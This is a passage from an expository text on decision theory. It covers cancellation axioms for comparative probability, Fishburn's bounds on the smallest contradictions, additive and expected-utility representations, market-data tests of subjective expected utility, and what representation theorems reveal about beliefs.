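A failure of cancellation becomes an ordinary cycle if we allow collections in which a horse can appear more than once. We start with the eight entries on the left sides of the bettor's four comparisons: a, a, b, c, c, d, d, e. We replace one d with a and c, then replace b and c with a and d, and then make the replacements given by the other two comparisons. According to her ranking, each replacement lowers the total probability, but the fourth brings back the original collection.

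*Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) develops this idea for any axiom that says the preference between two options stays the same when both are transformed in the same way. Independence is one example, because mixing two lotteries with a third is such a transformation. When the order of the transformations doesn't matter, a record of comparisons fits the axiom exactly when it satisfies a simple ban on cycles. In other cases, one also has to consider comparisons the person never made, because one of them may lead to a contradiction whichever way she would answer.

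Scott's theorem assumes that the bettor has compared all events. Suppose cancellation shows only that two copies of A are at least as likely as two copies of B. If her ranking is complete, the only alternative to A ≽ B is B ≻ A, and using that comparison twice gives a contradiction. If it is incomplete, she may have no view about A and B. Axioms for incomplete rankings therefore allow the final comparison to be repeated. *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability* proves that this condition is stronger than Scott's, given the other axioms. In an incomplete ranking, a missing strict comparison also doesn't show that two events are equally likely, so *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) treats "more likely" and "at least as likely" as separate kinds of data.

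### How many comparisons form the smallest contradiction?

Peter Fishburn measured how far an observer must go through the cancellation conditions. He considered rankings without ties that obey de Finetti's axiom, and counted the different comparisons in a contradiction, ignoring repeats. His f(n) is the smallest k such that, for n states, every ranking with no contradiction among k or fewer comparisons fits some probability. Comparisons with the impossible event count too. The results that Slinko collects are:

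| Number of states n | f(n) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 to 13 | n or n + 1 |
| 14 or more | n − 1, n or n + 1 |

The upper bound comes from the argument used for utilities built from features, where d unknown weights gave a bound of d + 1. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of the n states, so the bound is n + 1. For almost representable rankings the bound is n, because any comparisons that cancel must be ties under the almost-fitting probability, which leaves one dimension fewer.

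Fishburn proved the lower bound of n − 1 with a series of constructions and conjectured that it was the exact value. With six states it is. Of the 45,257 rankings that have no probability, 44,987 already contain a contradiction among four comparisons, and the other 270 contain one among five. But Conder and Slinko found a counterexample with seven states. They gave the states the weights 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11 and broke the ties as follows:

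| More likely | Less likely | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | 49 |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | 46 |
| {1, 3} | {2, 6, 7} | 51 |
| {4, 5, 7} | {1, 2} | 52 |
| {2, 4, 6} | {1, 3, 7} | 62 |
| {1, 3, 6} | {2, 4, 5} | 66 |
| {2, 4, 7} | {3, 5, 6} | 58 |

Every state appears equally often in the first two columns, so the seven comparisons contradict one another. Any six of them are compatible, and Conder and Slinko prove that the ranking contains no contradiction among fewer than seven comparisons. Checking every set of six comparisons would therefore reveal no contradiction.

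They also constructed a seven-state ranking in which the smallest contradiction uses seven different comparisons, one of them twice, so an observer who counts repeats must check combinations of up to eight. Marshall (2005), in *On the Existence of Extremal Cones and Comparative Probability Orderings*, constructed further counterexamples to Fishburn's conjecture for certain prime numbers of states. Slinko reports that this method works for 1,725 of the 1,842 primes between 132 and 16,000. He lists whether f(7) is 7 or 8 as an open question, and in 2023 Ibeling and colleagues still cited n − 1 and n + 1 as the general bounds.

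This uncertainty of one or two comparisons matters little in practice, because a linear program can check a whole ranking at once, as it can for lotteries. The growth of f(n) matters more, because it means no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every number of states.

### No finite list of conditions

Ibeling and colleagues prove that no finite list of *universal* axioms can replace the infinite sequence. A universal axiom must hold for all events, as de Finetti's does.

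Suppose there were such a list of axioms, each mentioning at most k events. Whether an axiom holds for k particular events depends only on how they overlap and how the person ranks their combinations. The events divide the states into at most 2ᵏ cells, so we can treat each cell as a single state when checking the axiom.

For every m from 6 upwards, Fishburn constructed a ranking over m states that no probability fits but that contains no contradiction among m − 2 or fewer comparisons. If m is large enough that 2ᵏ is at most m − 3, any k events give a coarser ranking with at most m − 3 states. Because f(n) is at most n + 1, checking m − 2 comparisons is enough for a ranking of that size. The coarser ranking passes this check, since any contradiction in it would also appear in the original. Some probability therefore fits the coarser ranking, so every axiom on the list holds for these k events.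 Since this is true of any k events, the original ranking satisfies the whole list, although no probability fits it.

One way around this result is to introduce new events. Ibeling and colleagues study a rule of inference called *polarization*, which John Burgess proposed in 2010, following an idea in the 1959 paper. It lets someone reasoning about likelihood assume that a new event, like a fair coin landing heads, splits a given event into two equally likely halves. Any conclusion that doesn't mention the new event still holds without that assumption. With this rule, a finite set of axioms that includes de Finetti's is enough.

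The coin reveals the contradiction in the five-horse ranking. Suppose the bettor thinks heads and tails are equally likely whichever horse wins. Her first two comparisons imply that b is more than twice as likely as a, so "b wins and the coin lands heads" should be more likely than "a wins". We can now derive this from de Finetti's axiom and transitivity. We apply the first comparison to the cases where the coin lands heads and the second to the cases where it lands tails. The events in the two comparisons no longer overlap, so we can add the comparisons, and the halves of c and d cancel. In the same way, her last two comparisons imply that "a wins" is more likely than "b wins and the coin lands heads". However she compares these two events, her answer will conflict with two of her earlier ones.

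### Options on a grid

A similar problem arises when an option has two features and its value should be the sum of a number for each. The features can be what an act yields in each of two states. In an example of Fishburn's that Slinko quotes, let an act yield 1, 2 or 3 if it rains and a, b or c if it doesn't. The numbers and letters stand for unspecified outcomes. Someone ranks the nine acts, from worst to best, as

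1a ≺ 1b ≺ 2a ≺ 2b ≺ 3a ≺ 1c ≺ 2c ≺ 3b ≺ 3c.

Her ranking is complete, transitive and independent between the states. Whatever happens in dry weather, she prefers 3 to 2 and 2 to 1 in the rain, and whatever happens in the rain, she prefers c to b and b to a in dry weather. Let u be the contribution of rain and v that of dry weather. Three of her comparisons then require:

- from 2a ≻ 1b, u(2) − u(1) > v(b) − v(a);
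- from 3b ≻ 2c, u(3) − u(2) > v(c) − v(b);
- from 1c ≻ 3a, v(c) − v(a) > u(3) − u(1).

Adding the first two inequalities gives u(3) − u(1) > v(c) − v(a), which contradicts the third. So no additive representation exists, and therefore no expected-utility representation.

This cannot happen if one state has only two possible outcomes. On a 2-by-m grid, a complete and transitive ranking that passes every check of two comparisons is additive, however large m is. The two-outcome state has only one utility difference, u(2) − u(1), so there are no separate differences in that state to add up.

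On a 3-by-3 grid, three comparisons are always enough, while 3-by-4 and 4-by-4 grids require four. Fishburn proved that an m₁-by-m₂ grid requires at most m₁ + m₂ − 1 comparisons, and at least m₁ + m₂ − 10 when m₁ and m₂ are both at least three. The number of comparisons required therefore grows without limit as the number of outcomes increases, even with only two states.

### When utilities are unknown too

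The unknowns in these tests are either probabilities or additive contributions, and they appear in the inequalities only as sums. Expected utility for acts multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown utilities, which causes difficulties even with a single choice.

Suppose someone would rather have $100 if it stays dry than $50 if it rains. Set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, and write v for u($50) and p for her probability of rain. The choice requires

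1 − p > p·v.

The values p = 0.9 and v = 0.1 satisfy 1 − p > pv, since 0.1 is more than 0.09. So do p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. But their averages, p = 0.7 and v = 0.5, do not, because 0.3 is less than 0.35. Helly's theorem and the separation argument both rely on sets that contain the average of any two of their members, so neither applies directly. The inequalities become linear in the utilities if an analyst fixes the probabilities, and linear in the probabilities if she fixes the utilities, but either way she would have infinitely many values to try.

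Products of probabilities and utilities can also force a probability to be irrational. If the same person is indifferent between $50 for certain and $100 if it rains, then v = p. If she is also indifferent between $50 if it rains and $100 if it stays dry, then p·v = 1 − p. So p² = 1 − p, and p must be (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Comparisons between events alone never force irrational probabilities, because if any probabilities fit them, some rational ones do too.

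Ibeling and colleagues find the same divide in the logic of probability. When statements compare only how likely events are, deciding whether they are consistent is *NP-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the statements also compare conditional probabilities, which involve products, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder.

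### Testing Savage with market data

In *Savage in the Market* (2015), Federico Echenique and Kota Saito avoid the products. They assume that an observer sees what a person buys at different prices, and that the person is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Her utility is then concave, meaning that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she has more money.

Suppose a shop sells claims that pay $1 in a particular state. Each week k the buyer has a budget and chooses an amount x for each state s, at a price q. If she maximises expected utility and buys some of every claim, the last dollar she spends on each must be worth the same to her. With a smooth utility function, this means

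P(s)·u′(x) = λₖ·q,

where u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar in a state where she already has x, and λₖ is the value of an extra dollar of budget in week k. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log P(s) + log u′(x) = log λₖ + log q.

The unknowns are now log P(s), log u′(x) and log λₖ, and the equation is linear in them. Concavity requires u′ to be no higher at a larger amount than at a smaller one, which is a linear inequality in the logarithms. Cancellation therefore works again, with products of prices in place of sums of probabilities.

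Echenique and Saito's axiom concerns lists of pairs of purchases in which the first amount is larger than the second. The purchases in a pair may come from different weeks and different states. If every state appears equally often as first and as second, and so does every week, then the product of the price ratios, first price over second, must not exceed 1. The axiom is necessary because the probabilities and the λ's cancel from the product, leaving only ratios of u′, each of which is at most 1 because the first amount is larger. Echenique and Saito prove that the axiom is also sufficient, so a finite set of purchases fits subjective expected utility with a concave utility function exactly when no such list violates it.

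Take a buyer who makes these purchases:

| Week | Price of rain claim | Price of dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 | 3 |

She bought more rain claims in week 2 than in week 1, and more dry claims in week 1 than in week 2. Across these two pairs, each state and each week appears once in the first position and once in the second. The price ratios are 2 and 1, so their product is 2 and the purchases violate the axiom. No probability of rain can explain why she bought more rain claims and fewer dry claims when rain claims became relatively more expensive.

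Her purchases still fit some utility function over combinations of claims. In week 1 she bought the first combination when she could have afforded the second, so she prefers the first. In week 2 she spent only $13 and the first combination would have cost $14, so she did not turn it down. An observer can therefore distinguish people whose purchases don't fit expected utility from those whose purchases fit no utility function at all.

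In *Decision Making under Uncertainty: An Experimental Study in Market Settings* (2019), Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito report an experiment of this kind. Students in a laboratory and members of a large panel of the US population divided budgets between claims on uncertain events, at prices that varied between decisions. In both groups, most participants' choices fit some utility function but not subjective expected utility. Most responded to price changes in the direction the theory predicts, but not closely enough to satisfy it fully. Assuming instead that people judge each option by its lowest expected utility across several probabilities, as theorists of ambiguity propose for Ellsberg's urn, explained no more of the choices.

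Failing this test does not prove that someone lacks a single probability. The axiom also assumes concave utility, so someone who likes risk can fail it while maximising expected utility. The test makes no allowance for error either, and with many budgets there are many lists in which one careless purchase can push the product above 1. But carelessness would also make it harder to fit any utility function, and most participants passed the test for whether one fits.

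## When do a few simple checks suffice?

In the five-horse race, a coin toss added new events, which broke the bettor's contradiction into shorter ones. Savage's theory relies on finely divided events in the same way. Finely graded outcomes, such as sums of money, can serve the same purpose, even with only two or three states.

### Breaking up a contradiction

Consider again the scientist who recorded preferences among acts that yield −1, 0 or 1 in each of three states. The record included these findings:

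- (−1, 0, 0) ~ (0, −1, 0);
- (1, −1, 0) ~ (−1, 1, 0);
- (1, 0, 0) ≻ (0, 1, 0).

No additive representation fits them, although they violate neither transitivity nor independence. Now suppose the outcomes are sums of money and the person can choose among other sums too. The scientist asks for an amount z that makes (1, 1, z) exactly as good as (1, −1, 0). In other words, z is the loss in state 3 that cancels a gain of 2 in state 2. Transitivity and independence then lead to a contradiction:

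| Line | Indifference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, z) ~ (1, −1, 0) | choice of z |
| 2 | (1, 1, z) ~ (−1, 1, 0) | line 1, the record and transitivity |
| 3 | (1, 0, z) ~ (−1, 0, 0) | line 2, with 0 in place of 1 in state 2 |
| 4 | (1, 0, z) ~ (0, −1, 0) | line 3, the record and transitivity |
| 5 | (0, 1, z) ~ (0, −1, 0) | line 1, with 0 in place of 1 in state 1 |
| 6 | (1, 0, z) ~ (0, 1, z) | lines 4 and 5 and transitivity |
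| 7 | (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0) | line 6, with 0 in place of z in state 3 |

Line 7 contradicts the record. If the scientist asks about every line, at least one answer must differ from the table. The first answer that differs violates either independence, which takes two comparisons to show, or transitivity, which takes three.

This works only if a suitable z exists. If no possible loss in state 3 is large enough to cancel a gain of 2 in state 2, one has to start with smaller gains and combine the results.

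### Measuring value in equal steps

The same kind of exchange can measure value. Suppose the walker compares bets that pay one sum if it rains and another if it doesn't. An observer reduces the payment for rain from $225 to $100 and asks how much more the bet must pay in dry weather to make up for it. With payments written as (rain, dry), her answers are:

- (225, 0) ~ (100, 25);
- (225, 25) ~ (100, 100);
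- (225, 100) ~ (100, 225).

If her preferences are additive, the increases from $0 to $25, from $25 to $100 and from $100 to $225 must be worth the same to her in dry weather, because each offsets the same loss in rain. The amounts $0, $25, $100 and $225 form a *standard sequence*, a series of outcomes in one state whose steps each offset the same exchange in another. If $0 has value 0 and each step adds 1, the four amounts have values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A walker who finds rain and dry weather equally likely and whose utility is the square root of the payment would give these answers, but the observer did not have to assume either.

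A smaller exchange gives smaller steps and a more precise scale. *Additive Representations on Rank-Ordered Sets. I. The Algebraic Approach* (Wakker, 1991) lists two conditions that make this measurement possible. *Restricted solvability* ensures that the steps exist by requiring that if one outcome in a state makes an act better than some target and another makes it worse, then some outcome makes it exactly as good. The Archimedean axiom requires every standard sequence between two fixed outcomes to be finite, so that no difference in value is infinite.

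The remaining axioms must guarantee that if two steps are equal by one exchange, they are equal by any other. Otherwise, the scale would depend on how the observer measured it.

### Debreu's theorem for additive preferences

With three or more states, independence is enough. Wakker's version of Debreu's theorem assumes that at least three states affect the person's preferences and that the possible outcomes in each state form a *connected* set, meaning one that does not split into two separate open parts. An interval of money is connected, but a list of three prizes is not. Under these assumptions, her preferences have a continuous additive representation if and only if they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Independence here means the sure-thing principle, applied to one state at a time.

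The table above shows why three states help. State 3 provided an amount z against which the scientist could weigh exchanges in the other two states. When there are only two states, independence says little. It holds for anyone who always wants more money in each state. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, gives an example with two goods, which we can read as payments x and y in two states. The person values each act at

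x + y + x·y².

The acts (1, 1) and (3, 0) are both worth 3, and (3, 2) and (8, 1) are both worth 17. Write V₁ and V₂ for the contributions of the two states. An additive representation would require

V₁(1) + V₂(1) = V₁(3) + V₂(0),

V₁(3) + V₂(2) = V₁(8) + V₂(1).

Adding the equations and cancelling gives V₁(1) + V₂(2) = V₁(8) + V₂(0), so (1, 2) and (8, 0) would be equally good. But (1, 2) is worth 7 and (8, 0) is worth 8.

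She violates the *Thomsen condition*: if (a, t) ~ (b, s) and (b, v) ~ (c, t), then (a, v) ~ (c, s). Debreu's theorem holds for two states if we add this condition. Triple cancellation, a similar condition that uses weak preferences, can replace both independence and the Thomsen condition, and violating it takes four comparisons. On finite grids, no fixed number of comparisons is enough. If the outcomes in each state form a continuum, each check of completeness, transitivity or triple cancellation involves at most four comparisons, though the person must have preferences over the whole continuum.

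We can also draw the two-state case as a graph, with rain payments on one axis and dry payments on the other. The graph has three families of curves: vertical lines of equal rain payment, horizontal lines of equal dry payment, and indifference curves. Preferences are additive if stretching the axes can turn all the indifference curves into parallel straight lines. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, online 2013), Debreu bases his theorems on a geometric result about three such families that Gerhard Thomsen first proved for smooth curves.

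The *hexagon condition* tests this with three payments in each state. If (r₁, d₀) ~ (r₀, d₁) and (r₂, d₀) ~ (r₁, d₁) ~ (r₀, d₂), then (r₂, d₁) ~ (r₁, d₂) must hold. On the map, the other six acts form a hexagon around (r₁, d₁), and the last indifference closes it. Given the other axioms and a continuum of outcomes, the hexagon condition is as strong as Thomsen's.

### One utility for every state

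An additive representation may use a different function for each state, whereas expected utility uses a single utility function, weighted by the states' probabilities. Suppose someone needs cash for a taxi when it rains, and values a bet at R + √D, where R is the payment in rain and D the payment in dry weather. Her preferences are additive. Written as (rain, dry), they include:

- (0, 25) ~ (5, 0) and (0, 100) ~ (5, 25);
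- (25, 0) ~ (0, 625) and (100, 0) ≻ (25, 625).

In dry weather, an increase from $0 to $25 is worth as much to her as an increase from $25 to $100, since each makes up for losing $5 if it rains. In rain, the increase from $25 to $100 is worth more. Expected utility rules this out because it multiplies both utility differences by the same probability within each state.

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility*, turn this into an axiom. Suppose act f with outcome α in state i is at least as good as act g with β there, but f with γ in state i is no better than g with δ there. Let F and G be the expected utility that f and g receive from the other states. Then

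P(i)·u(α) + F ≥ P(i)·u(β) + G,

P(i)·u(γ) + F ≤ P(i)·u(δ) + G.

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by P(i) gives

u(α) − u(β) ≥ u(γ) − u(δ).

If two comparisons imply that one tradeoff is at least as good as another, *tradeoff consistency* requires that no other two comparisons, in the same state or a different one, imply the strict opposite. Four comparisons can therefore expose a violation.

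Wakker and Zank state a theorem about preferences over all acts with finitely many states (at least two) and a continuum of outcomes. If the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (improving the outcome in any state improves the act), then they satisfy tradeoff consistency if and only if they have an expected-utility representation with a continuous utility function and positive probabilities.

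Standard sequences explain where the probabilities come from. Suppose an additive representation uses the functions V₁, …, Vₙ. Under tradeoff consistency, a series of outcomes with equal steps in one state has equal steps in every state. So each Vⱼ equals V₁ times some positive constant cⱼ, plus a constant that does not affect preferences. Taking u = V₁, we get

P(j) = cⱼ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

We can therefore measure how much the same improvement is worth in each state, and a state's probability is its share of the total. Finite records of acts were hard to test because they involved products of unknown probabilities and utilities. This method also avoids those products, because each inference compares two utility differences within one state, where the probability cancels.

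### Lotteries as prizes

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann created the intermediate options by using lotteries as prizes. An act might give someone a 30% chance of a prize if horse a wins and a 70% chance if horse b wins. One can mix two such acts state by state, so there is no need to subdivide the five states, one for each horse that could win.

In Wakker and Zank's restatement, preferences over these acts maximise expected utility, with a positive probability for every state, if and only if they are complete, transitive and monotonic and satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence and continuity. To see why, let b be the best prize and w the worst. In each state, replace the lottery by an equally good one that yields b with probability t and w otherwise. By monotonicity, the act is exactly as good as before, and we can write it as a list of chances (t₁, …, tₙ). Independence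 and continuity apply to mixtures of acts, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument gives each act a value that is linear in these chances:

V = P₁t₁ + P₂t₂ + … + Pₙtₙ.

If we assign a value of 1 to getting b for certain and 0 to getting w for certain, the weights add up to 1 and are the person's probabilities.

For example, suppose a bet that yields b if it rains is exactly as good as a 60% chance of b, and a bet that yields b if it stays dry is as good as a chance q of b. An even mixture of the two bets gives a 50% chance of b whatever the weather. By independence, this mixture is as good as an even mixture of the two chances. So ½ × 0.6 + ½ × q = ½, and q must be 0.4.

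Sarin and Wakker (1996), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, show that the acts themselves need not yield lotteries. They use a roulette wheel only for comparison. The probability of an event is the chance on the wheel that the person finds exactly as good to bet on. Beyond order, monotonicity and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for the wheel, with continuity extended to acts, they need two conditions:

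- If separate events H and H′ match separate sections R and R′ of the wheel, then "H or H′" matches "R or R′".
- An act is exactly as good as a lottery on the wheel that gives the same prizes in events with matching chances.

The proof takes half a page, and the set of acts need not contain every assignment of prizes to events, as Savage's does.

The bettor with five horses could not keep her ranking under these conditions. Whatever chances on the wheel she matches with the horses, the first condition determines a chance for every event, and at least one of her four comparisons must disagree with those chances. In Ellsberg's urn, someone may match black and yellow with a 25% chance each, and "black or yellow" with the known two thirds. This violates the first condition, which requires 50% for "black or yellow".

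### An event treated as a fair coin

Ramsey needed only one event of known probability. He looked for an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. She must also be indifferent, for any outcomes α and β, between getting α if the event happens and β if it doesn't, and getting β if it happens and α if it doesn't. We can then treat the event as having probability 1/2.

Every choice between two bets on this coin then compares two differences in utility. Write (α, δ) for a bet that yields α on heads and δ on tails. She finds (α, δ) at least as good as (β, γ) exactly when

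u(α) − u(β) ≥ u(γ) − u(δ).

Wakker and Zank derive a version of Ramsey's result from tradeoff consistency. With a continuum of outcomes, an agent maximises expected utility over bets on the coin if and only if her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, she is indifferent to swapping the outcomes, and the resulting ranking of differences is also complete and transitive. Three comparisons can show that this ranking is not transitive.

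Once we have the utilities, any other event's probability follows from an indifference. If x for certain is as good as a bet that yields y if event E happens and z otherwise, then

P(E) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

Suppose a walker's utility is the square root of the payment, and she is indifferent between $36 for certain and $100 if it rains. Then her probability of rain must be 6/10.

### Checking overlapping pairs of states

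A group of states is independent if, whenever two gambles give the same outcomes in all the other states, the person's ranking of them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are. If her preferences are additive, every group is independent. Checking that each single state is independent doesn't establish that every group is. In an example of Bergstrom's, which has goods in place of states, a commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when she also has ten gallons of gasoline, but not when she has none. The pair of car and bicycle is therefore not independent of gasoline, even though each good is independent on its own if she always wants more of each good.

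Ten states form 1,022 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all ten. William Gorman proved in 1968 that only a few of them need checking. His theorem concerns preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous over all combinations of outcomes. Every state must matter whatever the others yield. The outcomes in each state must form a space in which a continuous path joins any two points, with a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point, as fractions do among real numbers. Suppose groups A and B overlap, neither contains the other, and both are independent. Then these groups are independent as well:

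- the states in A or B;
- the states in both;
- the states in A but not B;
- the states in B but not A;
- the states in exactly one of the two.

For ten states, checking the nine neighbouring pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, …, {9, 10} is enough. By the last item on the list, {1, 2} and {2, 3} give {1, 3}, then {1, 3} and {3, 4} give {1, 4}, and so on for every pair. Overlapping pairs then combine into larger groups. Each single state is either the overlap of two pairs, as state 2 is for {1, 2} and {2, 3}, or what remains of a pair when the overlap is removed. This is the clearest case in which checking pairs is enough, because exposing a violation of independence in any of the nine pairs takes only two comparisons.

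The step from {1, 2} and {2, 3} to {1, 3} again relies on a standard sequence. Take three states in which more money is always better. Let φ(y) be the payment in state 2 that makes up for changing the payment in state 1 from a to a′:

(a, y, c) ~ (a′, φ(y), c).

Because {1, 2} is independent, φ(y) does not depend on c. Similarly, let ψ(y) be the payment in state 2 that makes up for changing the payment in state 3 from c′ to c:

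(a, y, c′) ~ (a, ψ(y), c).

Because {2, 3} is independent, ψ(y) does not depend on a. Starting from (a, y, c′), we can make the two changes in either order. One order leads to (a′, ψ(φ(y)), c) and the other to (a′, φ(ψ(y)), c). Both are as good as the starting point, so ψ(φ(y)) = φ(ψ(y)).

Now suppose the person is indifferent between (a, y, c) and (a′, y, c′). The first is as good as (a′, φ(y), c) and the second is as good as (a′, ψ(y), c), so φ(y) = ψ(y). Call this payment y₁. Then

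φ(y₁) = φ(ψ(y)) = ψ(φ(y)) = ψ(y₁),

which means that she is also indifferent between (a, y₁, c) and (a′, y₁, c′). Changing the common payment in state 2 from y to y₁ has made no difference. Repeating the argument covers y₂ = φ(y₁), y₃ = φ(y₂) and so on, which form a standard sequence. Smaller exchanges and continuity cover the payments in between.

According to Wakker, Murphy showed in *A Note on Weak Separability* (1981) that Gorman's theorem holds for connected outcome spaces, even without continuous paths. The independence must still be strict, because *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails under a weaker, nonstrict form.

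The intermediate acts must also exist. In his 1991 paper, Wakker describes someone who can compare only four acts, which she ranks

(1, 1, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, −1, 1) ≻ (0, 0, 0, 0).

She prefers (1, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, −1, 1), but she prefers (0, 0, −1, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 0). A test that changes one common outcome at a time does not detect this reversal, because no two of her comparisons differ in just one common outcome. If an observer could ask her to compare (1, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, −1, 1), either strict answer would conflict with one of her existing preferences.

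### From small regions to the whole

An observer may be able to check only small regions of acts, such as bets close to those the person already holds. Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, determine when this is enough. Their domain is a set of acts that need not include every combination of outcomes. It must be open, meaning that every act in it has a small region around it that also lies in the domain. Preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, and around every act there is a region on which they have an additive representation. A single additive representation then covers the whole domain if the following sets are connected:

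1. the domain itself;
2. every *slice*, the set of acts in the domain with a given outcome in a given state;
3. every *indifference class*, the set of acts in the domain that are exactly as good as a given one.

The proof starts with one small region and adds overlapping regions one by one, rescaling each new representation to match the existing one where they overlap. A connected domain ensures that this process reaches every act. Connected slices ensure that it never assigns two values to the same outcome in the same state. Connected indifference classes ensure that equally good acts receive the same total, even if they are far apart.

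If every combination of outcomes is available and the outcomes in each state are connected, all three conditions hold. A convex domain, which contains the straight line between any two of its acts, always satisfies the first two but may violate the third.

To show that the third condition is necessary, Chateauneuf and Wakker describe a domain with two states in which the person ranks acts by x₁ + x₂ within every small region, but strictly prefers (−1.4, 1.6) to (1.6, −1.4), although both sums are 0.2. We can build such a case from acts with payments between −2 and 2, of which at least one must be negative. On a map, this domain is an L, a square with its upper right quarter missing. Let the person value an act at

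- 2(x₁ + x₂) if x₁ is negative and the sum is positive;
- x₁ + x₂ otherwise.

The L and its slices are connected. Within any small region, a higher sum is better, so x₁ + x₂ represents her preferences there. But the acts with a sum of 0.2 lie in two separate pieces, one in each arm of the L. She values (−1.4, 1.6) at 0.4 and (1.6, −1.4) at 0.2.

No additive representation covers the whole L. To see this, we can use −1.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 as a standard sequence in both states. Her preferences include:

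- (−1.4, −0.4) ~ (−0.4, −1.4);
- (−0.4, −0.4) ~ (0.6, −1.4);
- (0.6, −0.4) ~ (1.6, −1.4);
- (−0.4, −0.4) ~ (−1.4, 0.6);
- (−0.4, 0.6) ~ (−1.4, 1.6).

In an additive representation, the first indifference implies that the step from −1.4 to −0.4 is worth the same in both states. The second and third imply that the remaining steps in state 1 are worth that amount too, and the last two imply the same for state 2. Going from −1.4 to 1.6 is therefore worth three equal steps in either state, so (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4) would have to be equally good. But she strictly prefers one to the other, so no additive representation fits all six comparisons, even though her preferences within each small region look consistent with one.

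The problem would have shown up if the square had included its missing quarter. The acts whose coordinates sum to 0.2 would then form a line from (−1.4, 1.6) through (0.1, 0.1) to (1.6, −1.4). She would be indifferent between the acts on this line within each small region and therefore, by transitivity, between the line's ends.

The pessimist who gives rain more weight when it is the worse state fails the theorem's assumptions in a different way. Her preferences have no local representation at the sure amounts, and removing these amounts splits the domain into two separate parts. A local test of expected utility must therefore include regions around the sure amounts. These regions also help show whether utility depends on the state. Far from them, the payments in rain and in dry weather do not overlap, so even someone with a different utility for each state would appear to have a single one.

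The theorem leaves out the edge of the domain because values there may be infinite. For example, if log x₁ + log x₂ represents someone's preferences over positive payments, no finite number is low enough for (0, 0).

### Regions that only approximate expected utility

A person can also maximise expected utility exactly within each part of the domain, but with a utility function that changes from one part to the next. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2016), in *What Are Asset Demand Tests of Expected Utility Really Testing?*, consider an investor who buys claims on three states with known probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Her utility for an amount c is

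−(e^(−p₁c) + e^(−p₂c) + e^(−p₃c)).

She maximises expected utility as long as the probabilities stay fixed, but her utility function changes when they do, so steps that were equal under the old probabilities may be unequal under the new ones. To rule this out, the authors extend tradeoff consistency to comparisons made under different probabilities. They cite an experiment by Matthew Polisson and colleagues, who varied the probabilities each participant faced and found evidence that utility can depend on the probabilities.

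Mark Machina's *local utilities*, which he introduced in 1982, describe preferences over lotteries that resemble expected utility only approximately. Suppose a smooth function V gives each lottery a value. At any lottery P, there is then a local utility function u_P that predicts the effect of small changes. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2024), in *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus*, define the derivative, mixing a small share t of another lottery Q into P changes its value by approximately

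t × (expected value of u_P under Q − expected value of u_P under P).

For tiny changes to a lottery P, the person behaves as if she maximised the expected value of u_P. But u_P may differ from one lottery to the next.

Take someone who values a lottery over payments from $0 to $4 at its average minus a tenth of its variance. If P has the average m, her local utility is

u_P(x) = (1 + 0.2m)·x − 0.1·x².

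She is indifferent between $1.60 for certain and an even chance of $0 or $4, since the gamble has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, which makes it worth 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 to her. Suppose each option is mixed evenly with $4 for certain. The first becomes an even chance of $1.60 or $4, which is worth 2.8 − 0.144 = 2.656. The second becomes a 25% chance of $0 and a 75% chance of $4, which is worth 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. She now prefers the second, which violates independence.

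Chateauneuf and Wakker's kind of argument cannot turn her local utilities into a global one, because it requires exact representations and hers are only approximate. Even in a tiny region, the average m varies from lottery to lottery, and the local utility varies with it. If every lottery had a region around it in which a fixed utility function represented her preferences exactly, the functions for overlapping regions would have to agree up to the choice of zero and unit, and she would maximise expected utility everywhere.

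Some weaker properties carry over from local utilities to the person's overall preferences. In this example, every local utility is increasing, since its slope is at least 0.2 for payments up to $4. If we gradually shift a lottery's probability from lower payments to higher ones, each small step raises its expected local utility, so the person prefers the final lottery to the original. Similarly, because every local utility is concave, she dislikes any increase in risk that leaves the average payment unchanged.

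## Do the axioms reveal real beliefs, and must a rational agent obey them?

Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability to every event for a person who satisfies his postulates. It does not show whether this number is how likely she really thinks the event is, or whether she would be irrational to violate the postulates. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways philosophers use such theorems. One is to define degrees of belief and utilities, and the other is to justify the rules that a rational person's beliefs should be probabilities and that she should maximise expected utility.

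### One set of choices, two probabilities of rain

The walker's choices fit a probability of rain of 0.6 and utilities of 10, 5 and 0. But suppose she actually thinks rain is unlikely, with a probability of 0.2, and cares more about what happens to her on rainy days. Every outcome is worth three times as much to her if it rains and half as much if it doesn't:

| Probability of rain | Encumbered in rain | Wet in rain | Encumbered in dry weather | Free in dry weather |
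|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

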